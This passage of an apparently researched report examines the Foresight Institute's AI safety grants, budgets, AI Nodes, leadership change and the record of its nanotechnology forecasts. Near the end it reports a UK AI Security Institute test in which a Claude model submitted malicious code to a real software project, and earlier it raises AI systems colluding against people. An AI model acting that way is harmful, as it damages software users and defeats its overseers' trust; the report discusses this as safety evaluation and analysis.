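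Brain emulations would have to come very early. In 2023 the neuroscientist Konrad Kording gave a Foresight seminar on what it would take to simulate the nervous system of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. The institute's proposed shortcut is the "lo-fi" emulation, which skips most of the biology. One version would train a model on video of a person's or animal's whole life, with no brain data. That might be quick enough, but it removes most of the reason to expect the result to be safe. A network that has learned to imitate someone's behaviour is an ordinary machine-learning system, and it may act quite differently in situations the video did not cover. Even a perfect copy would be only as trustworthy as the person copied, and that person never had the copy's ability to run at high speed or duplicate itself.

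The work on cooperation follows most directly from *Gaming the Future*. In a 2025 call for proposals, the Foresight Institute asked for AI systems that mediate human negotiations and for agents that find and enforce "Pareto-preferred" arrangements, which leave somebody better off and nobody worse off. If many systems of similar strength can make such deals, each has less reason to fight, and the others can restrain any that try.

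AI systems that are good at cooperating might cooperate with each other against people. The institute knows this, because it also funds ways to detect collusion. Pareto-preferred deals start from what each party already has, so they offer little to people who have nothing useful to the machines. A balance of power does not guarantee peace either, as Gubrud warned at the institute's 1997 conference.

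In the same appeal, the institute named two likely ways the programme could fail. The projects might turn out worse than expected, or the chosen fields might not matter much for AI safety even if the projects succeeded. The institute also invited applicants to investigate why a field might not be worth funding.

### Budgets, spending and donors

The institute was tiny when it turned to AI. It spent about $400,000 in 2016 and about the same in 2020, according to ProPublica's *The Foresight Institute*, a summary of its tax returns. Its annual spending then grew more than ninefold in four years. The table separates what the institute spent from what it announced. The figure for grants paid comes from Siviq and covers every programme, not just AI. A dash means these sources give no figure.

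| Year | Revenue | Total spending | Grants paid, all programmes | Announced annual budget for AI grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $0.50 million | $0.40 million | – | no programme yet |
| 2021 | $1.60 million | $1.05 million | – | no programme yet |
| 2022 | $2.40 million | $1.97 million | – | no programme yet |
| 2023 | $3.56 million | $2.62 million | – | about $1 million |
| 2024 | $9.36 million | $3.75 million | $1.47 million | $1.5–2 million |
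| 2025 | – | – | – | $4.5–5.5 million |
| 2026 | – | – | – | about $3 million, for the AI Nodes |

The smallest reported grant total is $440,000 for ten projects. It comes from the Foresight Institute's Manifund appeal and covers all grants since August 2023, which the institute called its "first grant round". The appeal is undated, so the total may not cover a full year. The institute wrote that it had found twelve more applications worth supporting, which together requested between $890,000 and $3.1 million, but that it could not afford to fund any of them.

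In November 2024 the Foresight Institute's *New funding category open in Foresight's AI safety grants* (2024) put the budget at $1.5–2 million a year. By May 2025 the institute stated in its rules that it awards $4.5–5.5 million a year, and in its 2025 call for proposals it wrote of continuing to fund about $5 million, as if the programme had already reached that level. It had not done so by the end of 2024. The institute's grants for all subjects came to $1.47 million that year, which was less than a third of the new figure, and even its total spending was lower than that figure.

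The announcement could still be accurate. The institute ended 2024 with $8.9 million in net assets, up from $3.0 million a year earlier, so it could have afforded one year at the higher rate. It also pays some large awards in instalments, so the amount it has promised can exceed the amount it has paid. But the $4.5–5.5 million figure comes from the institute itself, and the latest tax return that ProPublica summarises is for 2024, which is too early to confirm it.

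Nearly half of the 2024 revenue came from one gift of $4,486,088 that was neither cash nor publicly traded shares. Public copies of American charities' tax returns leave out donors' names, so the donor is unknown. According to the Manifund appeal, the AI grants also receive a recurring donation of about $1 million a year from an unnamed donor.

The largest identifiable donor is the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology and had sent people to the 2017 and 2018 meetings. Two of its pages, both titled *Foresight Institute* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), record grants of $1,000,000 in July 2023 and $290,000 that October. These total $1.29 million, but neither was for AI safety research. The first funded Existential Hope, a Foresight programme that promotes positive visions of the future, and the second funded both that programme and "tech trees",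 which map the open problems in a field. A third page with the same title (Future of Life Institute, 2026) records another $485,000 for Existential Hope in July 2026.

Foresight remains a small funder of AI safety. The Alignment Project, led by the British government's AI Security Institute, has £27 million available, over twenty times what Foresight paid in grants of all kinds in 2024. It chose its first 60 grantees from more than 800 applications.

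### The AI Nodes and the 2026 call

The institute now gives most of its AI support through the AI Nodes, hubs in San Francisco and Berlin that offer grants, computing power and free workspace. The institute's main page on the *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* also mentions an "xNode" in Cape Town. Applicants can ask for any combination of the three kinds of support, but the institute strongly prefers people who will work at a hub in person and gives money alone only in exceptional cases.

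The Berlin and Bay Area nodes were probably running by the first half of 2026, but their exact opening date is uncertain. The Foresight Institute's *AI for safety and science nodes in Berlin and the Bay Area* gives 31 December, almost certainly in 2025, as the deadline for the first round of applications. By June 2026, the institute's *About* page listed a manager for the Berlin node.

The call for proposals that the institute posted in September 2026, the Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, offers typical grants of $30,000 to $100,000. Many of the criteria are familiar from 2025, including the reduction of existential risk and feasibility before AGI arrives. A new one is that AI must do most of the work, so the institute would rather pay for computing than for large teams. The call has three strands:

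- local compute, meaning computers that individuals or communities physically own and control;
- coordination and accountability, which includes insurance against AI risks and independent bodies to assess them;
- AI-first science, which includes automated nanotechnology, whole brain emulation and biostasis, the preservation of bodies or tissue for later revival.

Computer security, one of the original three fields, no longer has its own strand. The case for local compute rests on the old argument for dividing power, since the institute fears that a few companies will control the machines everyone depends on. But giving more people powerful computers could prolong the period of danger discussed at the 2017 meeting, because many private owners are harder to supervise than a few large data centres.

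The science strand fits the criteria least well. The call describes it as work that "a good AI transition makes possible", so the institute treats automated nanotechnology as a benefit of getting AI right. But reviewers are supposed to score such projects on how much they reduce existential risk from AI. To meet that criterion, a nanotechnology project would need its own argument for how it reduces the risk, because the call does not provide one.

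### A change of leadership

The tax returns list Duettmann as research director in 2019 and as president from 2020, so she was in charge when the institute started the grants and the Nodes. According to the Foresight Institute's page *Allison Duettmann*, she was president and CEO until October 2026 and is now on the board. The page gives no reason for the change. In November 2026 the institute's *About* page listed Christine Peterson, who had co-founded the institute forty years earlier, as interim president. James Bennett, another of the three founders, was still a director. Applications for the 2026 call closed on 31 October and the review takes about three months, so the first decisions should come around the end of January 2027.

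## What supporters and critics conclude from the continuity

The institute's nanotechnology and AI years are connected partly by the people involved, above all Peterson. Supporters think the institute saw two great technologies coming and deserves credit for both. Critics think it was wrong about one world-changing technology and moved on to another.

### The supporters' case

*40 Years of Foresight*, the Foresight Institute's introduction to an anniversary film, lists machine intelligence among the subjects the institute's founders took seriously in 1986. It adds that most of these technologies are now "either working in labs or defining the actual research frontier". This is a generous test, since a technology can define the research frontier without ever working. The institute is more careful in its article on the 1989 conference, where it claims that the world has caught up with the idea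 of building machines at the molecular scale but concedes that machines which build more machines remain "the frontier".

A better argument is that the institute picks neglected subjects. It says it weighs how much attention a subject already gets against what its own community could add. By its account, it moved its AI meetings from AI races to computer security because many other groups had taken up governance. This is a sensible way to run a small organisation, because one early success can make up for several failures. But people often neglect a subject for good reasons, which the institute's supporters are not well placed to notice.

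Supporters can also point to the institute's practice in thinking about dangers early, as with the safety guidelines for machines that nobody could build. J. Storrs Hall did the same with AI. In a post for the institute from about 2009, he worried that the world might end up with "nano-weapons but no nanofactories", much as it had built nuclear arsenals and neglected nuclear power. Opponents of new technology compare it to giving loaded guns to children, and Hall thought there was some truth in that. But he wrote that AI could give the children an adult, a hope that depends on somebody first building a machine fit for that role.

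The statistician Cosma Shalizi read Drexler's *Engines of Creation* around 1990 and was convinced, but by 2004 he had stopped believing in the machines it describes. In *Nanotechnology* (1995), a notebook page he revised in July 2026, he still calls the book a model of "intellectually serious speculation". He thinks real nanotechnology would have come later, or not at all, without it.

Hall goes further and denies that the original idea failed. In his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* (2018), he argues that nobody refuted molecular nanotechnology and that funders declined to pay for it. He insists that it rests on "absolutely standard physics, quantum mechanics, and chemistry", according to Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology’s spring*. The same article estimates that his vision would raise American output to about 160 times today's level, enough to replace the country's entire stock of capital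 roughly once a week.

Hall told a similar story about AI in an earlier message to members, *Foresight — with Peripheral Vision*. In his account, researchers in the 1960s wanted a machine that could think. Then the money attracted politics, and funding moved to applications. The field built skills directly into programs and stopped studying how a machine could learn them. He thought nanotechnology had suffered the same fate two decades later. AI has since recovered so completely that the comparison is attractive, but it recovered because learning systems produced visible results, and most of the money came afterwards.

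The physicist Richard Jones, who argued for a nanotechnology modelled on biology, doubts that politics was to blame. In *The slow road to digital matter*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, he points out that proving a Nobel laureate wrong is a great way to build a scientific career, and that American academic quarrels did not bind anyone in Europe or Asia. Hall has estimated that success would cost $1 billion a year for a decade. Jones thinks that if this were right, somebody outside the United States would have paid it.

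Jones's reply is strong against the claim that molecular nanotechnology was easy and only American politics stopped it. It is weaker against the claim that the technology is possible but expensive, since few governments spend $10 billion on an idea most chemists reject. Hall is right that nobody has proved the machines impossible, but that is a low standard and gives no reason to expect success by any particular date.

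### The critics' case

In Soft Machines' *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, Jones recalls speaking at the institute's Vision Weekend in 2005, where he met Drexler, Merkle, Hall and Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing. They were kind to him, but he felt uncomfortable among so many people whose beliefs he didn't share. Most expected engineering to soon bring material abundance, an end to ageing, and machines that would merge with people or surpass them. The audience included bloggers, dot-com millionaires, senior people from the defence world and "the odd congressman". Jones thinks that twenty years later, the same outlook has hundreds of billions of dollars behind it.

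Jones's memories open a review of Adam Becker's book attacking that outlook. Becker, a science writer trained in astrophysics, calls it "the ideology of technological salvation". According to Jones, its followers believe that every human problem is a technical one, that solving it will be profitable, and that technology will let them escape ageing and death. Hachette's description of the book, *More Everything Forever* (2025), names Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman as targets. Henry Farrell notes in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025) that the book begins with Yudkowsky's ideas. Becker is therefore criticising a movement and its billionaires, while Jones draws the connection to Foresight from his own experience.

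Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres make a broader charge about the drive to build AGI. They coined the name TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism. On DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page introducing their 2024 paper, they ask how AGI became a dominant goal in AI and trace much of the motivation to these movements' ideas and, behind them, to eugenics. Foresight's clearest link to these movements is its loose overlap with the Extropians.

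The historian W. Patrick McCray also groups these enthusiasms together, but with less hostility. McCray (2012) writes that promoters of space colonies, AI, life extension and nanotechnology shared a belief in "rationality, systems, and control" and expected technology to bring desirable social change. This description fits the Foresight Institute, which drew many of its first members from a space-settlement society.

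Critics have more direct evidence that confidence exceeded the results. MIT Technology Review reported that Drexler declared at the institute's 1998 conference that "there is no controversy" about nanotechnology, because nobody's technical criticism had stood up. The chemist George Whitesides said that scientists' enthusiasm for most of Drexler's ideas had, if anything, fallen as expertise grew. The magazine also reported a complaint about the institute, that Drexler had refused to adjust his picture of tiny robots as nanoscience advanced. He later abandoned free-standing assemblers in favour of a desktop factory, so that complaint is out of date.

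Several writers now apply the lesson to AI. In *Techno-pipe dreams*, Philip Ball warns readers not to get "tricked again" after nanotechnology. Gizmodo's *Remember When Nanotech Was the Next Big Thing* compares the language of nanotechnology's promoters with Sam Altman's, though its writer thinks AI is here to stay. Similar sales talk is a reason to check the claims, but honest and dishonest promoters of a powerful technology would probably sound much alike.

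In a talk to effective altruists, *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Ben Garfinkel (2018) offered a more useful test. He warned of "justification drift", where a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change. Garfinkel, who is not the Simson Garfinkel who criticized Drexler in 1990, did not mention Foresight, Drexler or nanotechnology. He thought AI safety was more promising than most fields, but that the published arguments for it were thin.

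### An original interest that became the main business

Drexler had close ties to AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) told another session of the same conference that Minsky had chaired his doctoral committee, and he was still working on how advanced AI might develop. The founding book also had a chapter on thinking machines, so critics cannot say that Foresight became interested in AI only after nanotechnology had proved disappointing.

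The timing gives some support to critics who think the institute was looking for a replacement for nanotechnology. According to the Foresight Institute's own history, by 2005 it had identified the lack of a clear path from existing laboratory work to advanced nanotechnology as a major problem. It spent two years on a roadmap with the research organisation Battelle and released the 198-page result in October 2007. About two years later, it was also sponsoring a roadmap for AGI.

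Foresight would probably have dropped nanotechnology if it had simply been switching to a new product, but it kept the Feynman Prizes and still invites proposals for automated nanotechnology. The change in 2017 was mostly outside the institute, as AI researchers began to expect AGI sooner. AI had interested Foresight since its founding and became a main activity three decades later, when the technology had started to work.

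By Ben Garfinkel's test, Foresight's reasons for its interest in AI have changed. The institute first saw AI as a tool for designing molecular machines, later as a runaway danger, and then as a cause of races between states. Garfinkel admitted to similar changes in his own thinking, and said they might be sensible. Foresight's interest grew as AI improved, but money for AI safety grew over the same period, so the public record doesn't show how far the institute was responding to evidence and how far to donors.

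### Scoring the nanotechnology forecasts

Drexler disliked giving dates. When Senator Al Gore asked him at a 1992 hearing what might exist by 2010, he answered that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave but not how fast research would progress. He then gave his usual estimate that fifteen years "would not be surprising" for major applications. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher who reviewed *Engines of Creation*, had reported a more cautious figure of under fifty years.

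Drexler made a bolder prediction in *Wired* in 1993, according to a database of old predictions at Elon University. He said trends in miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015", with devices shrinking to the size of molecules and a million 1993 supercomputers fitting in a pocket. A good phone in 2015 could do arithmetic about as fast as a few of the best supercomputers of 1993.

The table adds the bets at the institute's gathering in 2000 and Hall's forecast, which needs more explanation below.

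| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, about 1986 | Molecular manufacturing in under fifty years | about 2036 | Not yet due |
| Drexler, 1992 | Major applications in fifteen years "would not be surprising" | about 2007 | Did not happen |
| Drexler, 1993 | Molecule-sized devices, a million supercomputers in a pocket | about 2015 | Did not happen |
| Traders at the 2000 gathering | 40–50% chance that somebody wins the Grand Prize | 2015 | Nobody won |
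| Hall, about 2008 | "The loop" closes in AI | 2018 | Partly true, and late |
| Hall, about 2008 | "The loop" closes in nanotechnology | 2028 | Not closed |

Every nanotechnology deadline that has passed was missed, but some of the forecasts were worse than others. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so zero is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The traders' estimate of about 45% scores about 0.20, which is unremarkable. The enthusiast who bought every coupon offered below 90 would score about 0.81, which is terrible. Drexler's fifteen-year forecast cannot be scored because "would not be surprising" could mean almost any probability.

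Others in the wider circle made worse predictions. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, expected "full molecular nanotechnology" around 2025, as Jones recalls. In a 2022 post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, Ben Garfinkel pointed out that Yudkowsky had predicted transformative nanotechnology "no later than 2010", with human extinction as the default result. Yudkowsky was about twenty and has since disowned his writing from that time. But the forecast is relevant to AI because, as Garfinkel understands it, it was a substantial part of the reason for founding the Singularity Institute. The institute's supporters hoped to build a friendly superintelligence quickly enough to deal with nanotechnology.

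These failures should lower confidence in AI forecasts that use the same reasoning. Drexler, Kurzweil and the young Yudkowsky argued that molecular machines were possible and that people would want them, and they based dates on those arguments. They had no measurement of how quickly the work was progressing, and Drexler had admitted to Gore that he could not supply one. An AI forecast that goes from "possible" to "soon" without such a measurement has the same gap. Forecasts that extend a measured trend avoid this problem, though they can fail for other reasons. The failures should also lower confidence in the people who made the forecasts, but not in Allison Duettmann, who led the institute into AI grants and only joined in 2015.

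### What Hall meant by the loop

Hall's forecasts are the best test of whether nanotechnology errors carry over to AI, because he forecast both in one sentence. In an undated message asking for donations by 31 December, he expected "the loop to close in AI sometime in the next decade" and in nanotechnology in the decade after. He probably wrote it in December 2008, two months before he became president, because it describes a series of AGI conferences that began in 2008 as going into its second year. As president in 2009, he repeated the forecast in simpler terms, with "real AI" about a decade off and real nanotechnology a decade after that.

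The loop was autogeny, or self-building, which Hall later made the theme of the 2010 conference. His example of a device without it was a car's satellite navigation unit, which would have amazed an AI researcher in the 1960s but does not help its owner build the next AI device. He thought the ability missing in AI was learning. Chess programs of his day played well because programmers had worked out the skill and put it in.

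He did well on that narrow point. In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself and beat one of the best conventional programs. But nothing in 2018 amounted to "real AI", and AI contributed little to building its successors.

By late 2026 AI does much more, though people are still involved. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempts by human experts on eight open-ended research tasks. Inventing a method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether two models could match a recent human training method they had not seen, and they achieved 15% and 2% of its gain. Google DeepMind found that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according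 to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026). Hall was right about the direction but early by most of a decade.

The nanotechnology half runs to the end of 2028, and its best evidence appeared in May 2026. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) describes placing pairs of carbon atoms on silicon by mechanical force. Merkle and Robert Freitas, both veterans of the institute's campaign, co-wrote it. The team worked at 4 degrees above absolute zero and inverted the microscope's usual arrangement. Tool molecules stood on a flat surface, each carrying one carbon pair under a protective iodine atom, and a silicon chip above them served as the building site.

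To place a pair, the team first removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip, leaving two reactive spots, and stripped the iodine from a tool. They then switched off the voltage and moved the chip and tool together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonded to the silicon. When they pulled back, the carbon's bond to the tool broke and the pair stayed on the chip. The team built an X from nine pairs (18 atoms), and in other runs added a second pair on top of the first to make a four-atom chain.

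Single placements worked 184 times out of 197, or 93%. Building two neighbouring chains takes four steps, and multiplying their success rates gives about a 70% chance of finishing without an error. At 93% a step, a hundred placements in a row would succeed about once in a thousand attempts without a way to correct mistakes. A second paper from the same company, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), describes adding carbon atoms to bare silicon and removing silicon atoms from it.

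John Clark (2026), in *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*, told the Extropians' email list that the May result proved the sceptics wrong. The result does show that a tool can reliably release its carbon, which counters the general form of Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection. It also makes Jones's verdict of "close to zero progress" somewhat too harsh. But the experiments cover only a few reactions on one material, and nothing they built can help to build anything else, so the loop is far from closed. Hall will very probably miss his second date.

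Rapid progress in AI might still help develop molecular nanotechnology. Jones thinks it would if politics had been the obstacle, but he is less sure it would if Drexler took the wrong lessons from biology, where molecular machines are soft, wet and constantly jostled. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* makes the related point that even a huge rise in economic growth would not tell us when a specific technology such as molecular nanotechnology would arrive.

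### Evidence that does not depend on the forecaster

A forecaster's record matters most when there is little other evidence. By Bayes' rule, hearing "soon" should shift a listener's odds according to how much more often the forecaster says it when it is true than when it is false. A forecaster who says "soon" about everything therefore gives the listener no information. At worst, the nanotechnology record is a reason to ignore the same people's predictions about AI rather than to believe the opposite.

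The evidence for what AI could do in 2026 does not depend on where the idea of AGI came from or who believed in it in 1990. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, March 2026) introduced a reasoning test on which people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The same month, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859, and a computer checked every step, as the Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) confirmed in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Becker may be right that a chatbot's apparent consciousness is an illusion, but that would not affect the proof's validity.

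They do not show that AI will cause a catastrophe, however, because capable systems would also have to act harmfully and people would have to fail to stop them. In a July 2026 test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reports that, when the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. It also reports that newer Claude models attacked less and that the original incident did no harm. This is good evidence that a capable model can behave badly, but an argument is still needed to get from there to human extinction, and Ben Garfinkel's demand that somebody spell it out is as reasonable as it was in 2018.

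The institute's grants have to be judged on separate evidence. AI that can break into computers makes the institute's early choice of computer security look sensible, but a security grant is worthwhile only if the resulting tools work and people use them. Fast progress in AI weakens the case for whole brain emulation, because emulations help only if they arrive before advanced AI.
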